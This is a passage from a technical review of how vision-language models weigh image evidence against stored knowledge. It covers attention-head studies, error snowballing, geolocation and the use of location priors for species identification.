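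Ortu and colleagues also checked whether the heads that favour the picture are simply the ones the model uses to recognise what is in an image. Setting these heads' attention to the image to zero didn't change accuracy on ordinary questions about which objects were present, but this intervention ($\lambda=1$) is much milder than the one that produced the 74%. A second dataset, of recoloured objects, gives better evidence that the heads have a stable role, because 13 of the 20 picture-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 of the 20 in Gemma were the same as in the first dataset.

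### Vision as the default

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, asked five models two questions about each of 467 recoloured objects. For a blue strawberry, the questions were "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" Both questions have a correct answer, just as a hippo can be in Colombia even though hippos are native to Africa.

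The models answered the "here" question correctly at least 86% of the time. On the "usually" question they scored over 91% when the picture showed the normal colour, but only 17.7 to 55.7% when it didn't. The question contained the word "strawberry", so the models didn't have to recognise the object before recalling its colour. Naming a species in the question may likewise help a model recall its range, but the picture may still override what it recalls.

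The researchers kept only the recoloured objects for which a model had answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 objects per model. They copied the outputs of attention heads at the last token from the run on one question into the run on the other, and identified the heads that shifted the answer most. Then they set the outputs of all these heads to zero. The table shows how often this replaced a correct answer with the competing one.

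| Model | Heads removed | "Usually" answers changed | "Here" answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models answer from the picture by default, and that answering from stored knowledge depends on a few heads, mostly in the second half of the network. Some of these heads redirect information. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, for example, they attend less to the picture when the question says "usually". A few later heads write the answer. Removing MLPs also affected the "usually" answers more than the "here" answers, but generally had a weaker effect than removing heads.

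The way the researchers chose the heads may exaggerate the asymmetry. They looked for heads whose output depended on the question, so some of those heads may carry the instruction in the word "usually". Without that instruction, a model would naturally describe the strawberry in the picture.

When the researchers instead kept the question fixed and changed the picture, they found a partly different set of heads. Removing these heads changed 40.6% of the "here" answers and 1.4% of the "usually" answers in the smaller Qwen model. The figures were 32.1% and 3.8% in LLaVA-NeXT, but only 1.8% of the "here" answers changed in the larger PaliGemma. So in some models, answers from the picture also depend on particular heads, though less than answers from stored knowledge do.

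A smaller test, with 17 to 33 absurd images per model, is closer to the case of an animal in the wrong place because it included objects in unnatural environments, such as a snowman in a desert. Removing the heads that the researchers identified on these images changed 38 to 59% of the answers from stored knowledge and 4 to 14% of the answers from the picture. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

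### Two groups of heads or one override

Both studies find that models usually follow the picture over the stored fact, and that a few late attention heads have a large effect on which one they follow. Ortu and colleagues describe two groups of heads with opposing effects, while Lietzow and colleagues describe one group that overrides a default.

Ortu and colleagues' main intervention changed both groups of heads at once, so either group might have produced most of the effect. Removing only the picture-favouring heads, on the same examples, would show whether the picture's word depends on them or also reaches the output by other routes.

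The prompts also differ. "The wolf is howling at the" doesn't specify whether to use the picture or general knowledge, whereas "usually" signals general knowledge. A caption can contain both kinds of wording, such as "a hippo standing in a river in", which is ambiguous like the wolf sentence, and "native to", which signals general knowledge. If the comparison holds, the heads that Lietzow and colleagues found would matter more for naming the hippo's native range than for naming where the photo was taken.

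Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied cases where models answer with the stored fact instead of what the picture shows. They asked ten models with up to 72 billion parameters about recoloured objects, and the picture's colour scored higher than the usual one in 58 to 96% of cases, depending on the model. When a model answered "yellow" for a blue banana, probes could still read the blue from its hidden states about as well as when it answered correctly, so the model had the information but didn't use it in its answer.

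One of their results seems to contradict Lietzow and colleagues, but the two experiments varied different inputs. This one used the same question with different pictures. Copying the last token's hidden state from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one, and likewise for other objects, switched the answer from the picture's colour to the usual one at most 1% of the time. Copying the states at every position did so 60 to 84% of the time. When only the last token's state was replaced, later layers could still get "blue" from the visual tokens. Lietzow and colleagues used the same picture with different questions, and the effect of the question is easier to transfer through the last token.

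Copying the states at every position amounts to swapping the pictures, so "yellow" may simply describe the new one.

### When the picture is harder to read

For some properties, models default to stored knowledge over the image. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar subjects, including animals and logos, and asked models to count their parts. One image showed the three-stripe Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models averaged 17% accuracy. Removing the backgrounds added 21 percentage points, so the surroundings had helped trigger the familiar answer.

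The colour of a banana or strawberry is easy to see, whereas an extra stripe takes careful counting. A photo's location is harder still to identify, since a model usually has to infer it from vegetation, buildings or signs. Scenery therefore probably overrides a stored geographic range less easily than a blue strawberry overrides "red". A Colombian flag might have a stronger effect than an ordinary riverbank.

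### From a wrong name to a wrong range

Before a model writes a species' name, it can give several names some probability. Afterwards, only one of them is in the text. If $v$ is the picture, $s$ is a possible name and $r$ is a range, the overall probability of writing that range after a name is

$$P(r\mid v)=\sum_s P(s\mid v)\,P(r\mid s,v).$$

Suppose a model looking at a jaguar writes "jaguar" with probability 0.6 and "leopard" with probability 0.4. After "jaguar", it continues with "native to the Americas" 90% of the time. After "leopard", it does so only 10% of the time, and otherwise gives the leopard's range in Africa and Asia. Over many captions, the model writes "native to the Americas" in 58% of them (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). But once it has named the animal in a given caption, the chance is either 90% or 10%, depending on which name it wrote.

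The 10% depends on how strongly the written name affects the rest of the caption when the picture still shows a jaguar. If the picture still influenced the range, the caption might read "a leopard, a big cat native to the Americas", with the wrong name and the right range. Researchers could measure this by giving a model the jaguar photograph and the unfinished caption "A leopard, a big cat native to", then repeating the test with a blank image. If the probabilities for the next word were the same, the written name would be determining the range.

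The model may also invent a species name, in which case there is no correct geographic range to recall. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, the models that invented species names most often on one set of test images also did so on a second, independently sampled set.

Paraselli and colleagues gave models false statements about buildings, and the results suggest that other text in a caption can also affect recall. When the statement was about a building's country, Gemma 3 12B kept its stored answer 83% of the time if the question showed the building, but only 2% if the question named it. By analogy, an earlier mistake in a caption about where an animal lives might be harder to override once the caption has named the animal.

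However, the effect depends heavily on the model. The gap was 13 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and almost zero in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt also presented the false statement as context for the answer, which may give it more weight than a model's own earlier words. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably close the gap between pictured and named subjects.

### Measurements of errors that spread

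The closest measurements of such chains come from conversations. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), an early example, simulated conversations in which a false description of a picture came before a question about it.

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to six turns and tested 11 models on 2,000 conversations. The user introduces something false in the third turn, refers back to it in the fourth and asks the model to reason from it in the fifth. In the sixth, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four models.

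| Model | First question | False premise (turn 3) | Reasoning from it (turn 5) | Told to look again (turn 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7 | 51.5 | 5.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 46.7 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 65.2 | 76.4 |

Qwen3-VL-8B often rejected the false premise at first but almost always accepted it two turns later. Kimi K2.5 was hardly affected, so this kind of error doesn't have to spread.

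The recovery in the last turn suggests that the information from the picture was still available. This makes sense in a model such as LLaVA-1.5, where later text can't change the hidden states of the visual tokens. But the questions differ between turns, and some are harder than others. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy had already dropped to 34.0% in the second turn, before the user had said anything false. The instruction to look again may also have hinted that something was wrong.

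In these conversations the false information comes from the user, whereas in captioning it would come from the model's own earlier text. No known study measures how often a wrong species name leads to a wrong range within one generated description. A study could collect captions in which a model misnames the animal, then check whether the stated range fits the written name or the animal in the picture. The two species would need clearly different ranges, as leopards and jaguars have.

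### Landmarks in the wrong place

Replica landmarks provide a partial comparison for displaced animals. *GeoReasoner* (2024), which introduced a model for locating street views, reported that it failed to distinguish the Eiffel Tower from replicas in New York and Hangzhou. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HoloGeo*, collected 3,000 photographs with misleading cues of this kind, such as an Eiffel Tower lookalike in Las Vegas. They measured a landmark's pull by hiding it:

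$$\mathrm{BI}=\log P(\text{Paris}\mid\text{whole picture})-\log P(\text{Paris}\mid\text{tower hidden}).$$

If hiding the tower lowered the probability of Paris from 0.8 to 0.1, the score would be log 8, or about 2.1. The same calculation could measure how much a hippo in a photo raises the probability a model gives to the photo being taken in Africa.

GPT-4o placed 30.5% of the photographs within 25 km of the right location, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed 16.8%. Zhou and colleagues selected photographs that had misled a larger Qwen model, so these figures don't show how common such mistakes are. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better on a standard set of mostly landmarks (27.9%) but worse on one with more varied scenes (11.5%), so some of the misleading photographs may be hard to locate even without the landmark's influence.

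A replica is also a different building from the original, so a model that puts the Las Vegas tower in Paris has probably misidentified it. A model can identify the hippo in Colombia correctly and still get its location wrong. A relocated landmark, such as the London Bridge now in Arizona, would be a better comparison.

Text in a scene can also mislead a model. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) edits the signs in photographs to test how 20 models handle conflicting place names. In one original scene, from Holland, Michigan, the signs may suggest the Netherlands although the surroundings look North American. *GeoContext* (2026) tests how models respond when a user supplies a misleading location.

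### Describing a hippo in Colombia

The model might move the scene and write "a hippo in an African river". As in the replica errors, the most recognisable thing in the picture would determine the location. The model could still have the hippo's native range right, so a test that checked only the range would miss the mistake.

It might instead call the animal something else, perhaps a tapir, which would fit South America. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) found that unexpected surroundings can interfere with recognition. GPT-5, for example, failed to report a train in an office. In a pilot test, four models scored between 96 and 100 out of 100 when asked about objects that fitted the scene, but only about 58 to 61 when the object was present but out of place, or absent but likely in that scene.

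The pilot used the same images for both sets of questions, but each set had only 50 questions, and the two sets covered different objects. A vehicle beside a baseball field may be smaller or harder to see than a player's bat, so the surroundings may not explain the whole drop. A model would be much less likely to mistake a hippo for a tapir if the hippo filled the picture.

The experiments on recoloured objects suggest that a model might also describe a photo of a hippo in Colombia as "a hippo, an animal native to South America". It would have recognised the animal and the place but given the photo's location as the native range, much as models shown blue strawberries answer "blue" when asked what colour strawberries usually are. An accurate caption would give the native range and the location separately, as in "a hippo, native to sub-Saharan Africa, in what appears to be Colombia".

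To test for this, an experimenter could paste the same hippo into an African scene and a South American one. For each picture, the model would answer two yes-or-no questions: "Was this photo taken in South America?" and "Is this animal native to South America?" Asking the model separately to name the animal would show whether it still identified the animal as a hippo.

Lietzow and colleagues recommend a similar design for their own work, pairing every question with every picture, which would help show what the heads they found do. If the heads only carry the instruction to answer from general knowledge, removing them should affect answers about native range by a similar amount in both scenes. If they help resolve the conflict, removing them should harm those answers much more when the hippo is in South America.

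## Using a known location to decide which species is shown

In the example of the hippo in Colombia, the model had to infer the location from the scenery. Many wildlife photographs include coordinates recorded by the phone or camera, and comparing these with the ranges of different species can help identify the one shown. The European toad and the spiny toad look alike but live mostly in different parts of Europe, so knowing that a photograph was taken in Spain makes the spiny toad more likely.

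### Multiplying two kinds of evidence

Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, derive a rule for combining a picture $I$ with a location $x$ to identify a species $y$. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(y\mid I,x)=\frac{P(I,x\mid y)\,P(y)}{P(I,x)}.$$

The rule assumes that the picture and the location are conditionally independent. This means that once the species is known, knowing the location doesn't help to predict what the picture looks like. $P(I,x\mid y)$ then splits into $P(I\mid y)\,P(x\mid y)$. Applying Bayes' theorem to each part, and dropping everything that is the same for all species, leaves

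$$P(y\mid I,x)\propto\frac{P(y\mid I)\,P(y\mid x)}{P(y)}.$$

An image classifier supplies $P(y\mid I)$. The location prior, $P(y\mid x)$, is the probability of meeting each species at that place before looking at the picture. If all species are equally common overall, dividing by $P(y)$ doesn't affect the final result, so the rule is to multiply the two probabilities for each species and rescale the products to add up to 1.

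Suppose two lookalike species have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 based on the picture, and 0.05 and 0.60 based on the location. Multiplying each species' two probabilities gives 0.03 and 0.24. Dividing these products by their sum, 0.27, gives about 0.11 and 0.89, so the second species is now the more likely answer. Because the second species is 12 times as likely as the first based on the location, the first would need a probability above about 0.92 based on the picture to be the more likely answer overall.

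In practice, some species are more common than others, and both the classifier and the prior may give common species higher scores. If so, multiplying the two counts how common a species is twice. If the first lookalike were three times as common as the second in the data, dividing their scores by their shares of the data, 0.75 and 0.25, would correct for this and change the answer to 0.04 and 0.96.

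The independence assumption is also only approximately true. Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge that a picture's background may contain information about location. If a classifier scores "gorilla" higher partly because the forest looks African, multiplying by a location prior counts that clue twice.

The rule works well despite these approximations. On iNat2018, a collection of iNaturalist photographs of 8,142 species, it raised the accuracy of Mac Aodha and colleagues' classifier from 60.2% to 72.4%, or to 72.7% when the prior also used the date. On photographs of 100 everyday concepts, such as "band" and "ipod", location raised accuracy by only about half a point, presumably because such things are found almost everywhere. iNaturalist reported in 2023 that its location prior, the Geomodel, raised the accuracy of its top suggestion from 75% to 87%.

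Some of this gain may come from how people label the photographs. A commenter on iNaturalist's announcement doubted that anyone can reliably tell California's three tree frogs apart by appearance, yet nearly all the identifications match a published range map. If people use location to choose between similar species, a location prior will score well partly by reproducing their choices.

### What models get from coordinates

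A vision-language model could in principle work without an external prior, because it has stored information about species' ranges and can read coordinates in its prompt. *Seeing Is Locating* used its GeoDecisions benchmark to test this on decision models, which give a probability for each label on a list instead of generating text. Four were open-weight and adapted from Qwen and Gemma language models. Their probabilities can be used directly in the product rule.

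Most of these models can't handle thousands of labels, so the researchers gave them 20 species to choose from for each photograph. These were the top predictions of an image classifier trained on the same collection, in shuffled order. The list included the true species for 92% of the photographs, so a random choice would be right about 4.6% of the time.

On iNat2018, the open-weight models chose the correct species at most 18.5% of the time when given only the coordinates and this list of 20 candidates. A location encoder, a small network trained to predict species from coordinates, scored 48.9%. Both scores also depend on the picture, because the classifier used it to choose the candidates.

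Giving the open-weight models coordinates along with the picture raised their accuracy by 5.4 to 7.0 percentage points across iNat2018 and an earlier collection, iNat2017. The researchers then left the coordinates out of the prompt and multiplied each model's probabilities by the location encoder's. This raised accuracy by 12.9 to 14.0 points on iNat2017 and by 25.2 to 26.7 points on iNat2018.

On iNat2018, two of the models scored 51.9% and 54.8% with the prior, only 3 to 6 points above the location encoder alone. Much of their large gain therefore comes from adding a strong predictor to models that were weak at telling these species apart. A classifier trained on the photographs had less room to improve, and went from 60.2% to 73.5% with the same prior.

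### Missing ranges or unreadable coordinates

As with the earlier questions about tigers at points in Thailand, the models may not have stored these species' ranges, or they may have stored them but failed to connect the coordinates with the right places.

Another part of *Seeing Is Locating* supports the second explanation for some kinds of geographic knowledge. The researchers asked the models to rate 2,000 places on properties such as temperature and population density, then compared the order of the ratings with real data, where a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. When the researchers identified places by coordinates, the correlations were 0.69 to 0.88 for temperature, rainfall and infant mortality. For population density, night-time lights and built-up area, they were no more than 0.40 in every model except GPT-6 Luna. When the researchers gave addresses instead, the correlations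 for these three properties rose to 0.69–0.87.

The models therefore contained more information about those places than they could produce from coordinates. The researchers suggest that temperature changes smoothly over long distances, while population density can change within a few kilometres. Species ranges fall in between. Rough coordinates are enough to distinguish an African ape from an Asian one, but not two toads whose ranges meet in France.

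The comparison with the location encoder also overstates the gaps in the models' geographic knowledge. The encoder was trained on other photographs from the same collection, so it could learn which species contributors photograph most often in each place. A model with perfect range maps would still lack that information, and it couldn't use ranges alone to choose between species that live in the same place.

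The researchers did not test place names with the species photographs. An experimenter could convert each photograph's coordinates into a country, a region and a nearby town, then give the model the same picture and the same 20 species with coordinates, with names or with both. If names brought most of the gain that the external prior brings, the model must already store much of the information about species' ranges. If names helped no more than coordinates, the model would more likely lack that information, although it might also have failed to apply it to the picture.

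Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models Is a Readout Limit*, used a similar design for positions within a photograph. Qwen3-VL-4B chose the right one of nine positions for an object 68.5% of the time when the options were in English, but 20.0% when they were pixel coordinates. When the question gave the position and the model had to name the object there, using coordinates instead of English lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, which could have been chance. GeoDecisions also puts coordinates in the question, so this result doesn't predict a large benefit from place names. The result may not carry over to geographic coordinates, though, because the model has to recall what lies at a latitude and longitude instead of finding it in the picture.

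Frontera Del Valle also paired each coordinate with the wrong name to see which one the model followed. With pixel coordinates, it chose the option that matched the name 25.0% of the time and the one that matched the coordinates 16.0%. With coordinates on a scale of 0 to 999, which Qwen3-VL's developers use in training, it followed the coordinates 45.0% of the time and the name 14.0%. For species, an experimenter could label coordinates in Borneo "Republic of Congo" and ask which great ape someone is most likely to see there. An answer of "gorilla" would mean the model had followed the name, and "orangutan" would mean it had followed the coordinates.

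A further test could distinguish whether a model stores species' ranges from how well it combines them with a picture. The experimenter would ask the model in text whether each of the 20 species lives in the named region, convert its answers into a prior, and multiply that prior by the model's image probabilities. *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping* (2023) evaluates range predictors in a similar way, by how much they improve an image classifier, using 282,974 photographs of 39,444 species. If the model's own answers improved its accuracy more than putting the place name in the prompt did, the model would have the ranges but combine them poorly with the picture. Nothing in the design of the late attention heads that affect conflicts between pictures and stored facts makes them follow the product rule.

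### How much weight a location hint gets

People often describe a location loosely, and sometimes wrongly. *GeoContext* tested how five vision-language models use such descriptions when they are given street photographs, which came from 109 sites in 30 cities. In one task, the prompt said "I took this photo near" a place 0.5 to 6 km from the actual site, and the model had to name where the photo was taken.

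The models answered with the hinted place itself 24.6% of the time. This hardly depended on how far the place was from the pictured site, which the prompt didn't reveal, or on whether people commonly use the place to give directions. It depended more on whether the models could usually locate the site from the picture without a hint. They repeated the hint in 29.6% of answers for sites they usually couldn't locate that way, and in 18.6% for the other sites.

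Relying more on the hint when the picture is uninformative is consistent with the product rule, which gives back the prior when the picture fits every answer equally well. But a hint such as "near the museum" should spread probability over the whole neighbourhood, and the models often put it all on the museum. The task also required an answer, so a model that recognised nothing had few names to give other than the museum's.

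Warning the models that the hint might be inaccurate raised accuracy by 3.9 points at the easier sites but had no clear effect at the harder ones, where the pictures contained few clues to use instead. A close-up of a moth on a leaf may be more like the pictures of the harder sites, so a warning might do little to stop a wrong location from affecting the model's choice of species.

In another task, the models had to say whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a named place. The false claims were off by up to 6 km. The table shows how often each model accepted true and false claims, and how often it gave a confidence of at least 0.8 when it accepted a false one.

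| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False acceptances with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| All five | 69.9% | 37.7% | 83.8% |

Claude Opus 5 accepted few false claims partly because it rejected most claims, including over half of the true ones. To separate this caution from the ability to tell true claims from false ones, *GeoContext* uses

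$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $H$ and $F$ are the shares of true and false claims accepted, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that accepts both equally often scores 0. The rates in the table give about 1.9 for Gemini, 1.1 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

When the researchers replaced the photo with one from another continent, the models accepted only 5.0% of the claims. Large location errors are therefore easier to catch, at least in photos of city streets with buildings and signs. Errors of a few kilometres rarely matter for a species' range, and no known study has tested larger errors on wildlife photos.

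### When a location prior misleads

A prior does most harm when it gives a very low probability to the species in the picture. If that probability is zero, no picture could change the answer. If the prior gives an escaped animal 0.001 and a native lookalike 0.60, the evidence in the picture would have to favour the escaped animal by more than 600 to 1. Raising the lowest values to 0.02 would reduce this to 30 to 1, but would also slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs.

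According to iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?*, the site goes further than multiplying and by default shows only visually similar species that the Geomodel expects nearby, unless there are none. In iNaturalist's 2023 tests, this filter removed the correct species from the suggestions for 6% of observations.

The Geomodel can miss introduced species. iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* (2024) cites Italian cave salamanders in Germany, which the model did not predict there despite more than 60 observations of a well-documented population. Species whose ranges are expanding are also difficult. The Joro spider, native to Asia, is spreading across the southeastern United States, and the Geomodel rated two sightings in Boston as highly unusual.

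Such cases are rarer than mistakes. When an expert checked the 223 most geographically unusual of 2.1 million dragonfly observations, 197 (88%) had been misidentified. Some of the other 26 were real discoveries, including a slaty skimmer in Colorado that extended the species' known range. A system that always followed the prior would correct many errors but also hide the records that show a species spreading. iNaturalist therefore also uses low scores to flag observations for people to check.

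A prior can also be wrong well inside a species' range. In a post on iNaturalist's forum, *Geomodel Hexagons Still Lacking Basic Error Checking*, a user describes suggestions for Sequoia National Park that included a shrub with no records there and left out a close relative with many.

A location prior trained on more sightings can cover introduced populations, but it then matches the species' native range less closely. In 2023, iNaturalist was training its Geomodel on captive and cultivated records as well as wild ones, and the model predicted a South African protea in California and Australia. This prediction is useful for identifying a plant in a Californian garden, but it would be wrong as a map of where the plant is native.

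A vision-language model could make a similar mistake by using the supplied location to decide an animal's native range as well as its name. An experimenter could test this by showing a model the photograph of the tiger in the Berlin zoo three times, with Berlin's coordinates, with Mumbai's and with none, and asking each time what the animal is and where it is native to. The tiger is easy to recognise, so neither answer should change. A model that makes the mistake might still say "tiger" but give its native range as Europe when the coordinates are Berlin's.
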